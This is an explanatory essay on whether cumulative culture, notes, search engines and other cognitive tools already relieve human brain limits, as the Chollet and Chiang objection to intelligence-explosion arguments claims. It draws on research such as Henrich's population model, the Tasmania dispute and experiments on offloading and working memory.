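# Whether culture, writing and tools already let people escape the limits of individual brains

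## The argument that tools have already freed people from brain limits

The human brain has physical limits. It passes signals slowly compared with a computer, works on only a few items at a time and needs decades of education to reach an expert's level, and most of what it has learned is lost when the person dies. People have long worked around these limits with cognitive technologies such as numerals, notebooks, libraries and computers. The term covers anything made or learned that helps a person remember, calculate, reason or communicate. How far these aids have lifted the limits is a question for psychology and history, and it is now also disputed in debates about artificial intelligence.

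The dispute is about headroom, the distance between what people can do and what a mind free of biological limits could do. Those who think the headroom is large usually cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine would design better machines and leave human intelligence behind. His definition doesn't show that anyone could build one, so supporters also point to the brain's limits. If a slow organ with a tiny working memory can do science, they argue, a fast one with a huge working memory ought to do far more. Critics reply that people have never done science with their brains alone.

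### The limits and their figures

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and relate at one time. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates its capacity at three to five units. Experimenters briefly show people coloured squares, hide them and ask whether one has changed. Accuracy drops when there are more than about four squares. A unit can be large. A chess player, for example, sees a familiar cluster of pieces as one unit. Some texts, including *Artificial Stupidity*, still give George Miller's older figure of seven plus or minus two, but Cowan argues that silent rehearsal and grouping inflate that number.

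*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on information at about 10 bits a second, while their senses gather about a billion bits a second. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. The paper uses the example of an advanced typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. Claude Shannon estimated that English is so predictable that each further letter carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. This rate counts only differences that change the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a different key changes the text, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not.

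Similar calculations work for quite different feats. The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* reports that in 2023 an American teenager, Tommy Cherry, solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, or roughly 5 bits a second over the whole attempt.

The exact number depends on the task and the method. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, then fitted a model to their accuracy. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control, which selects and prioritises information, at 3 to 4 bits a second. *The restless brain* cites estimates of 100 bits a second or less for conscious awareness. Even 100 bits a second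 is far less than the eyes take in.

A more serious complaint is that the 10 bits leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover when they trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting these signals would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. So the figure describes how fast a person settles deliberate choices, not the brain's total computing power, for which *Artificial Stupidity* cites an upper estimate of about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

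The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second and the slowest at about one. Physiologists measure this speed by stimulating a nerve at two points and dividing the distance between them by the difference in arrival time. In electronic computers, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020), signals travel at around 10<sup>8</sup> metres a second, about a million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibres. How much faster an electronic mind would think also depends on how many steps a thought takes, which nobody knows.

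Training and death set limits on a longer timescale. A research scientist is enrolled in education for about twenty years between first school and doctorate. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years, so a scientist who finishes training in the late twenties has perhaps four decades of work ahead. None of that training passes automatically to the next person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the large-headroom view, complains in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that every new human has to start over from scratch.

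The last limit is that nobody can copy a trained brain. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound on the brain's storage capacity, calculated by multiplying about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by about 5 bits each. That gives 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or about 60 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. But no instrument can read all those synapses in a living person or write them into another brain. A trained AI system, by contrast, is already a set of files that can be copied. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, calls replicability the most obvious advantage of machine intelligence, since anyone with more data centres can run more agents in parallel.

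### The objection, premise by premise

The best-known objection to all this comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library. He set it out in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, and returned to it in posts of March 2026. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a closely related case in the New Yorker. Put together, their reasoning runs:

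1. Human ability has grown enormously, while human brains have hardly changed.
2. The growth came from culture, tools and institutions.
3. Culture, tools and institutions relieve the same limits on which the headroom claim rests.
4. So the speed, memory and recall of machines are mostly things that people can already obtain.

Chiang and Chollet agree on premise 1. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang (2021) sees no reason to believe that people born ten thousand years ago were less intelligent than people born today, and says they had the same ability to learn. Chollet, in a passage that MIRI reproduces, imagines a gifted person of that time who knows a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and has never learned to read. He says this person had the potential, but their surroundings gave them little to use it on. In this argument, "ability" has to mean what people can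 get done with everything around them, because the enormous growth in ability would be much harder to show if it meant what they can do alone and empty-handed.

The main support for premise 2 is that if brains stayed the same, something else must explain the growth. Chiang illustrates this with double-entry bookkeeping, Cartesian coordinates and calculus. He writes that Newton had to be highly intelligent to invent calculus and that inventing it did not make him more so, but it let everyone after him solve problems that had been out of reach and then devise stronger mathematics. Chollet, in a passage that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes a scientist at the moment of a breakthrough who hands much of the problem to computers, other researchers, paper notes and mathematical notation. Chollet suggests that one person's own thinking may matter little more to the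 whole than a single transistor matters to a chip. He also says that children who grew up outside human culture never developed human intelligence, though he admits that the evidence is scarce.

An unchanging brain could still hold progress back. Crivello gives the example of Einstein, who worked out special relativity as a patent clerk while other physicists had university posts, better libraries and more colleagues to talk to. If surroundings mattered most, one of those physicists should have made the discovery. One example cannot settle how much individuals matter in general. But while tools explain why people achieved more in the year 2000 than in the year 1000, they do not explain why, in a given year, one person with good tools got further than another.

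The argument depends most on premise 3, which does not follow from the first two, and neither Chollet nor Chiang argues for it limit by limit. The telescope greatly increased what astronomers could find out without improving their working memory or shortening their training. A tool can increase ability by lifting one of the limits on the list or by making possible something unrelated to them, and only the first counts against headroom. The machine advantages Chollet names in his posts are processing speed, working memory, and unlimited memory with perfect recall. He does not mention long training, death or copying, which are also on the list. One can extend the argument to them, since books outlive their authors and schools pass on what the dead knew, but that requires support from the history of books and schools, which Chollet's remark about individual tools does not provide.

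Premise 4 is almost word for word what Chollet wrote. In the posts, which Noahpinion quotes, he grants that machines will escape several biological bottlenecks but describes the benefits as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". "Mostly" allows for exceptions, which he does not specify.

The same posts make a second, separate argument. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a critical blog post by Towell, explains the idea as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks smart humans are close to the bound, though not quite at it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view differently, arguing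 that in many fields people already do about as well as the unpredictability of events allows. None of this depends on notebooks or computers. A critic could accept that tools relieve every limit on the list and still think humans are far from the bound, or the reverse.

### Where Chollet and Chiang differ

Chollet treats tools as part of intelligence itself. "We are our tools", he wrote in 2017, and he described the brain as one module in a much larger cognitive system. Chiang distinguishes tools from intelligence. He says someone who multiplies with Arabic numerals will beat someone using Roman numerals but is no smarter, just as someone who tightens a bolt with a wrench is no stronger than someone using pliers. Comparing their strength would require giving both of them a wrench. Chollet's view implies that ten thousand years of invention made people more intelligent, while Chiang's implies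 that people only got better tools. They can therefore agree about every historical fact and still disagree about whether a machine is smarter than a human.

Chollet and Chiang also disagree about the pace of progress. In 2017 Chollet argued that civilisation improves its own problem-solving at a roughly linear rate because bottlenecks cancel the gains from feedback. Chiang thinks that innovation is speeding up, and describes a technological explosion driven by billions of people using cognitive tools. In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but disagreed about the pace of progress, because scientists use each advance to make the next. For example, physics improves computers, which then run simulations that improve physics.

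Speed is the one machine advantage that Chiang examines closely. He imagines an AI program as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year and so doing a century of work. At a thousand lines of code a day, it could almost write Windows XP, which supposedly had forty-five million lines. Chiang doubts that it would produce a smarter AI, since that takes a research breakthrough, and an average programmer may never have one, however long they work. Watson and Crick stayed active for decades after their 1953 paper on DNA, yet other people invented DNA sequencing and the polymerase chain reaction. Chiang discounts machine speed because a fast mind working alone misses what a large community would find. Chollet also discounts it, but on the grounds that people can get speed from their tools.

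Chiang's reasoning is therefore weaker when applied to large numbers of fast minds. He recognises this, and says an intelligence explosion among AI programs is possible if someone could duplicate human civilisation in software by running eight billion human-equivalent programs, though he thought this would probably be too expensive. He also considers a cheaper version. He estimates that only one person in several thousand can earn a physics doctorate, so a developer might need several thousand programs to get one physicist. That estimate assumes that talent is as rare among AI programs as among people. Crivello instead assumes that once developers have one very capable program, they can make a million copies of it.

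When they wrote also matters. In 2021 Chiang wrote that even one human-equivalent AI was a long way off. By 2026, after an AI model had disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, Smith thought it increasingly clear that machines are smarter than people, though uneven in their abilities. Chollet's posts are also from this later period, which may be why he concedes machine advantages in them that he had little reason to discuss in his 2017 essay.

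### Three jobs and two tests

Checking premise 3 requires identifying what a given tool takes over. Any mental task involves storage (holding information), operations (transforming it) and direction (choosing the goal and the next step). When someone multiplies 47 by 86 on paper, the page stores the partial results. The person performs the operations by multiplying and adding single digits, and provides the direction by deciding to multiply and keeping the steps in order. A pocket calculator takes over the operations as well, but the person still has to decide which numbers to multiply.

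The division matters most for working memory, whose limits people easily mistake for a shortage of storage. Towell points out that someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but must still think about how they relate a few at a time. He uses Miller's estimate of seven items, and Cowan's lower estimate would make the gap wider. His post offers no experiment, and a good diagram or equation may let a person grasp many relations as one unit. But a tool that solves the storage problem could still do little to increase how many variables a person can relate at once, so "unlimited memory" could refer to either of two quite different gains, storing more or relating more at once.

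One way to measure how much a tool relieves the brain's limits is to compare how well the same person does a task with the tool (assisted performance) and then without it (unaided skill). The difference is what the tool contributes on that task, though years of using it may raise or lower the person's unaided skill.

The other comparison gives different people the same aid, as Chiang does with his wrench. If a calculator has removed the limit on arithmetic, people who know how to use one should get nearly the same answers at nearly the same speed, whatever their skill at mental sums. If large differences remain among people with identical equipment, the cause could be a limit of the brain, but it could equally be schooling or practice, so the comparison works best between people with similar training.

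Both comparisons need a clear definition of equipment. Here, an equipped person is someone together with the education, records, instruments, software and colleagues normally available to them. Chollet does not specify in his posts whether "externalized cognitive tools" include AI systems. Smith takes him to mean the computing tools that people had before AI. On that reading, premise 4 is a bold claim that evidence could overturn. If the tools include AI, premise 4 is nearly true by definition, because a person who can run a machine can use all of its speed and recall.

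## How culture builds knowledge that no single person could

Chollet and Chiang both credit culture with the growth of human ability, and anthropologists have worked out in some detail how that could happen, through a process they call cumulative culture. Each generation inherits knowledge and technique and adds to them, until the total exceeds what one person could invent in a lifetime. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams gives the example of the kayak, which nobody, however clever, could design from scratch.

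### How small improvements add up

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how hunters in West Greenland came to put a keel on the kayak. When guns arrived, hunters could not use them afloat, because the kayak veered off course while they picked up the gun and took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his boat, which did not help. He then fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters still copied it, but badly, and hid their plates below the waterline out of embarrassment. These plates kept the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and over the next fifty years hunters turned them into the modern keel.

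Nobody planned this result. The younger hunters copied a man with a good reputation, accidentally made their copies different from his, and kept the difference because it worked. Adding the plate combined a Greenlandic boat with part of a European one. Anthropologists find the same steps of selective copying, small changes, retention and recombination in many other technologies.

Copying has to be selective to benefit a population. Boyd and his co-authors explain why with evolutionary models. Someone who copies avoids the effort and risk of experimenting, so copying spreads. But as more people copy, fewer test anything themselves, and what they copy is more often out of date. Copying spreads until this disadvantage cancels the benefit, and by then the population does no better on average than one in which nobody copies. Culture helps only if it also improves the information people have, for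 example because learners choose to copy the most successful people.

Small changes matter because they are much more likely to succeed than large ones. If a bow is already fairly good, about half of all slight random changes will improve it, while a drastic change will almost always ruin it. A person who inherits a good bow can spend a lifetime on the next improvement, whereas animals that cannot imitate start again from the same poor first guess in every generation.

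Recombining existing designs can produce a better bow without anyone having a new idea. A hunter might copy the shape from the best bowmaker in his own community and the sinew plaiting from the best hunter in the next one. He doesn't need to know which feature matters, because copying the thickness, taper and plaiting gives him a more powerful bow even if only the plaiting adds power. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) describes generations of learners as sharing one long calculation that none of them would have the time or mental capacity to do alone.

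### Stranded explorers and forgotten kayaks

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who helped develop this account, often supports it with cases of European explorers who got stranded in places where local people lived well. Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 had two ships, a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped it at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

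Franklin also had more than a hundred men to feed, while Amundsen's party numbered seven, so local knowledge was not the only difference between them. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a better test, because they were already used to living in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older people who knew most, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the community had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), although fish were plentiful in the streams. Boyd and colleagues report that people remembered these things but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Their later kayaks looked like the Baffin Island design, which suggests that they copied the boat rather than reinvented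 it.

### Chains of learners in the laboratory

Historical cases cannot show what the people involved understood. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, measured understanding directly. They gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a sloping rail as fast as possible. The wheel goes faster with the weights close to the axle, and it accelerates better if its centre of mass starts high. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and saw the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds. To test their understanding, everyone also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

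The wheels got faster along the chains, but the test scores did not improve. In some chains participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Derex and colleagues found that most of these theories dealt with only one factor. People who inherited a one-factor theory tried a narrower range of settings and came to understand less about the other factor.

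So a technology can improve even when its users' understanding of it does not. The wheel is an easy case, though, because people learn its exact speed after every attempt. An engineer who knew both principles could probably have found a fast setting in one or two tries. Understanding may therefore save a lot of time even when people can improve a technology without it.

Chains can also pass on methods of thinking. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 3,450 people in 20 populations of 12 generations each. Each participant had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and the two swapped places if they were out of order. Participants earned a larger reward for using fewer comparisons. Six images have 720 possible orders and each comparison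 has two outcomes, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than ten comparisons, while checking every pair takes fifteen.

A few participants discovered efficient procedures that computer scientists already knew as sorting algorithms. Complex algorithms survived when later participants could choose whom to learn from. When they could not choose, simpler methods that were easier to pass on often replaced the complex ones. This is good evidence that selective copying preserves rare discoveries, but individuals still had to make the discoveries. Yang, Thompson and Kidd, in *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task* (2025), later found that some children asked to arrange hidden animated rabbits by height also discovered efficient methods without anyone to copy.

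### How many learners a skill needs

Copying usually loses something. An apprentice's first net is worse than the master's, and if every generation fell short in this way the skill would disappear. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when a population can make up the loss. In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and the average skill changes in each generation by

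Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- z̄ is the average skill, and Δz̄ is its change from one generation to the next.
- α is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the original. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- β is how widely the copies vary.
- N is the number of learners in contact with one another.
- ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula subtracts a loss from a gain. The gain comes from copying the best person, who in a group of N people exceeds the average by β ln N. The loss is the amount by which the average copy falls short of that person, α − εβ. This is slightly less than α because Henrich assumes a lopsided spread of results, in which a few lucky copies turn out very well and raise the average. A larger β speeds improvement because the next generation copies only the best attempt.

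Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e<sup>α/β − ε</sup>. For a skill with α/β = 7, only about one learner in 1,100 does better than the person they copied, and the skill declines in any group smaller than e<sup>6.423</sup>, or about 616 learners. The table gives the change in skill per generation, in units of β, for three levels of difficulty.

| Learners in contact | α/β = 6 | α/β = 7 | α/β = 8 |
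|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +0.28 | −0.72 | −1.72 |
| 1,000 | +1.48 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +2.87 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, people keep improving the easier skills but gradually lose the hardest one. Someone may occasionally reinvent it, but copying errors will cause it to be lost again. Henrich did not measure α or β for any real skill, though he hoped experimental archaeologists would estimate them. Without those estimates, his formula explains why there might be a threshold but can't be used to calculate the population size needed to keep making nets or boomerangs.

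### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost technology. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape, an archaeological site on the Tasmanian coast, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago. Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer, which the model allows for skills that are easier to learn.

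Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and calculated that 800 to 1,000 adults could have learned any one craft. A group with that many potential learners would, by his formula, lose skills with α/β above roughly 7.3 to 7.5.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices. Greased skin, for instance, may have kept out the cold and wet better than clothing. In response, Henrich points to the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who used bows, seal nets, fishing spears and sewn capes in a similar but harsher climate. They had kept in touch with the mainland.

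The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* includes this point in the evidence against the model. The Inuit seem to be an example, since the Netsilik lived in small groups and made elaborate equipment. Henrich can reply that the model's population size, N, includes everyone in contact, even people in neighbouring groups. That makes the model harder to test, because a census no longer gives the right number.

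Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the evidence and the assumptions. They argue that bone points are the only artefact that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians continued to make harder things, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. (Henrich describes the same boats as crude rafts, which women sometimes swam beside and pulled.) If the Tasmanians lost an easy skill while keeping harder ones, the model cannot explain the loss.

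Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies usually copy the most skilled person, since most studies find that children learn mainly from their parents. In Vaesen's simulations, when learners copied the most common behaviour, larger populations were no more skilled than small ones. The team found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two of them linked larger populations to more complex culture.

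Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, pointing out that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a tenth of the time, skills rise or fall a tenth as fast but the threshold stays the same. They also objected that several of the unfavourable studies had used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours. Contact between groups mattered in a simulation reported in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, where the correlation between population and complexity rose from 0.27 to 0.47 as camps adopted more from one another. But a simulation's results follow from its assumptions, so they cannot establish what happened in Tasmania. Henrich and his co-authors left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote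 that little in the theory depended on it.

The reply answers the criticism of the assumptions better than the criticism about bone points, so Tasmania is weak evidence for a population threshold. The example of the Polar Inuit supports a simpler claim, that a group can lose useful knowledge when the members who know it die, and their descendants may fail to recreate it even when they badly need it. The argument for cumulative culture depends only on this claim.

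### Whether this makes the individual brain unimportant

The historical evidence can show that culture matters, but it cannot show that brains matter little, because all of it compares people with the same kind of brain. Franklin's sailors and the Netsilik belonged to one species, and Henrich assumes in his model that every human group has the same cognitive abilities.

Measuring how much of human ability comes from the brain would require giving human culture to a different brain. Several families have tried. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. She learned some household habits, but after nine months she could not speak. Boyd and colleagues, who think culture explains most of human success, accept that upbringing cannot turn a chimpanzee into a human. Chollet's example is the reverse, children with human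 brains who grew up outside human culture. If the reports about them are accurate, human ability requires both a human brain and human culture.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues studied how human mental abilities differ from those of other apes by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes between 33 and 36 per cent. At this age, then, children are much better than apes at learning from others but about as good as chimpanzees at handling objects. The comparison somewhat favoured the children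 because the testers were human. Toddlers also have most of their mental growth ahead of them, so the results are weak evidence of how adults compare.

In other experiments, an adult opens a puzzle box using some steps that are plainly useless. Chimpanzees mostly skip those steps, while children copy everything. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but copying everything would work better with a technology that nobody understands. These findings suggest that individual brains may contribute to culture mainly by learning well from others rather than by inventing alone.

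Boyd and his co-authors also think that culture and brains evolved together. Once there was plenty of valuable knowledge to learn, natural selection would have favoured brains that could acquire, store and retrieve more of it. They suggest that this may explain the rapid growth of the human brain over the last 500,000 years. The evidence is indirect, since fossil skulls show brain size but not how their owners learned. But a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and it is hard to see why evolution would have kept enlarging it if culture had made its capacity unimportant.

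Individual capacity also matters in Henrich's model, the one best known for stressing population size. Reducing α/β from 7 to 6 lowers the threshold from about 616 learners to about 227. If β stays the same, that reduction also adds as much to average skill each generation as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. Adding learners brings diminishing returns, since going from a thousand to a million helps no more than going from one to a thousand. Better learners would not always speed up improvement, however, because if they also made more uniform copies, β would fall and there would be fewer lucky improvements to select.

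The working memory of individual learners may limit how much they gain from a larger group. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants in a chain made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, yet planes improved over the generations only in chains where each person saw one earlier participant's work, and there only about as much as when people practised alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra planes overloaded working memory and made it harder to pick out what to copy. This was one task, and other experiments have found that larger groups do better. But learners in a larger group still have more examples to compare when choosing what to copy.

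None of this proves that a brain better than ours would achieve much more. Perhaps our ancestors needed only enough capacity to start cumulative culture, and further capacity made little difference after that. Chollet could accept everything said about apes and still hold that view, but he would need separate evidence for it, because the history of culture shows only what people with human brains have achieved.

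Culture eases the limits set by death and the shortage of time in a single life. A boatbuilder can start from centuries of other people's trial and error, and a good design can outlast everyone who worked on it. But each person still has to learn through watching, listening and practice, and some knowledge is lost along the way. The more a culture accumulates, the more there is for a newcomer to learn.

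## What notes, search engines and other external memory relieve

People who cannot learn everything they need can keep some of it outside their heads. Notes, diaries, computer files and search engines are mostly used for this kind of storage. Using them is a form of cognitive offloading, which the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define as physical action that changes what a task demands so that it takes less mental work. Writing a shopping list and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture are both examples.

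### How much a reminder helps

Some of the clearest measurements come from research on reminders. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this research and cites diary studies in which 50 to 70 per cent of everyday memory failures involved forgetting to do something the person had intended to do.

Gilbert invented a computer task to study how people deal with this, and described it in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*. Participants see ten numbered circles in a box and drag them in order to the bottom edge. At the start of each round they get an extra instruction, for example to drag number 3 to the top instead. They can either keep the instruction in mind or move circle 3 next to the top edge straight away. Its position then reminds them what to do when they reach it, much as a parcel left by the front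 door reminds people to take it with them.

Participants used this trick much more often when they had three instructions to remember instead of one, and more often when arithmetic questions interrupted them. People who had to rely on memory alone made the most mistakes under these conditions, so participants were using the trick when their memory was most likely to fail.

In a harder version, participants forgot roughly 45 per cent of the instructions when they used their own memory and roughly 5 per cent when they used reminders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites several studies in which external aids also greatly improved memory in everyday life.

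The harder version also tested whether people use reminders sensibly, by giving them fewer points for items they remembered with help. Suppose someone remembers 55 per cent of items unaided and all of them with reminders. If each item remembered unaided earns 10 points, relying on memory earns an average of 5.5 points per item. Using reminders would therefore raise this person's score if each item remembered with one earned 6 points, but not if it earned 5. Most people used reminders more often than would have earned them the most points.

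One reason is that they underestimated their own memory. People use more reminders when they are less confident, even when their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. In one experiment, easy practice rounds and encouraging feedback made participants more confident but no more accurate, and they then relied less on reminders. But even overconfident participants used too many reminders. Paying people for good performance reduced the excess without removing it, which suggests that they were also avoiding mental effort. Habit matters too. Participants who had to use reminders in the first half of an experiment tended to keep using them when they had a choice.

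A reminder stores information for a person, but the person still has to decide when to set one, so even an almost perfect store is of limited use to someone who does not realise they need it. Children under nine knew they would forget more with three instructions than with one, yet they did not set more reminders for the harder rounds. Adults aged 65 to 84 did worse than adults under 31 even when both groups were free to set reminders, and the older adults overestimated how well they would remember.

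### Reasoning with everything on the page

Towell's example of a notebook with 500 variables suggested that people can store more information without being able to relate more of it at once. Graeme Halford and colleagues at the University of Queensland tested this difference in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students experienced with the kind of data in the experiment. Each participant looked at a bar graph and completed a written description to match it.

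The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If that difference in strength also depended on whether the cakes had icing, it would be a three-way interaction. Every variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed four bars, a three-way eight, and a five-way thirty-two.

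Larger graphs contain more information, which could make them harder for reasons unrelated to the number of variables. The researchers therefore compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, because both take eight bars and about the same number of words. For the same reason, they compared one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions they did no better than chance. UQ News (2005), the university's news service, quotes a participant on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

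The data was all on the graph, so nobody had to memorise it, and a larger notebook would not have helped. The limit of about four variables is close to Cowan's estimate of three to five units for working memory, although the two experiments look quite different. Halford had described the practical consequences some years earlier, when he told UQ News (1998) that people in demanding jobs typically have the knowledge and skill a task requires but get into difficulty because they have to combine too much of it in a single decision.

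This was a small experiment, and the researchers chose problems that are hard to divide into parts. Many real problems are easier to divide. A statistician can test for a five-way interaction by adding and subtracting the heights of the thirty-two bars in a fixed pattern, without picturing how the five variables fit together. Layout can also help. *Get the unbalance right* cites research in which people got more information from a complex graphic when they could rearrange its elements. These methods change the problem into one that a person can handle a few pieces at a time, which storing the data in a notebook does not do by itself.

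### Looking up a subject one has not studied

A search engine gives access to far more than any notebook, but it made up for little of the expertise needed to answer GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. The questions were meant to be impossible to answer with a web search. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs got 65 per cent right and skilled non-experts 34 per cent, even though the non-experts could use the web. Guessing would produce 25 per cent, so the non-experts, with their intelligence, general education and the web, scored nine percentage points above chance, compared with forty for the experts.

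*GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary, describes the non-experts as PhD candidates in other fields, so they were not ordinary members of the public. Chiang's test gives different people the same aid, and here people with less training in the subject did much worse even with access to the web.

The gap is this large partly because the researchers wanted questions that skilled non-experts would fail. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a search engine answers typical science questions. The expert score also depends on which questions are included. LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI benchmarks, lists 81.3 per cent for experts on the 198 questions of the Diamond subset and gives the 65 per cent separately. The comparison does show that, for some questions, web access is a poor substitute for training.

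According to the commentary, GPQA tests whether someone can retrieve information, not whether they can reason. Even if that is right, it does not support the claim that search engines give everyone unlimited memory, because the non-experts had the web and still could not retrieve what they needed. Searching well requires knowing which terms to enter and recognising a relevant page, and both skills usually come from having studied the subject.

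In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) distinguish between remembering where to find something and remembering the thing itself. A student may remember that she can ask an AI system to explain photosynthesis without remembering how plants turn sunlight into energy. Oakley and her co-authors argue that expertise depends on schemata, organised patterns of knowledge that people build through practice and recall. A person who keeps looking things up instead of learning them ends up with shallow schemata.

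This would explain why access to information does so little for working memory. Chess players have to learn to see a cluster of pieces as one unit. A beginner who finds the same cluster in a book of chess positions still has to look at the pieces one by one. The book can help the beginner learn the pattern, but the beginner will see the cluster as one unit only after learning it.

### What happens to memory when people save things

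External storage also affects what people remember. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google effects on memory*, reported four experiments on the "Google effect". Participants typed memorable statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain" (Harvard Magazine, *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*). Half of them expected the computer to save what they typed, and half expected it to erase everything. Across the experiments, people remembered less of the information when they expected to have it later, but they were better at remembering where to find it.

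Another of the four experiments tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered trivia questions, then pressed a key to indicate the colour of words while remembering a six-digit number. They responded more slowly to computer words such as "Google", especially after hard questions. The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer had made people think of computers, so the computer words distracted them from the colours.

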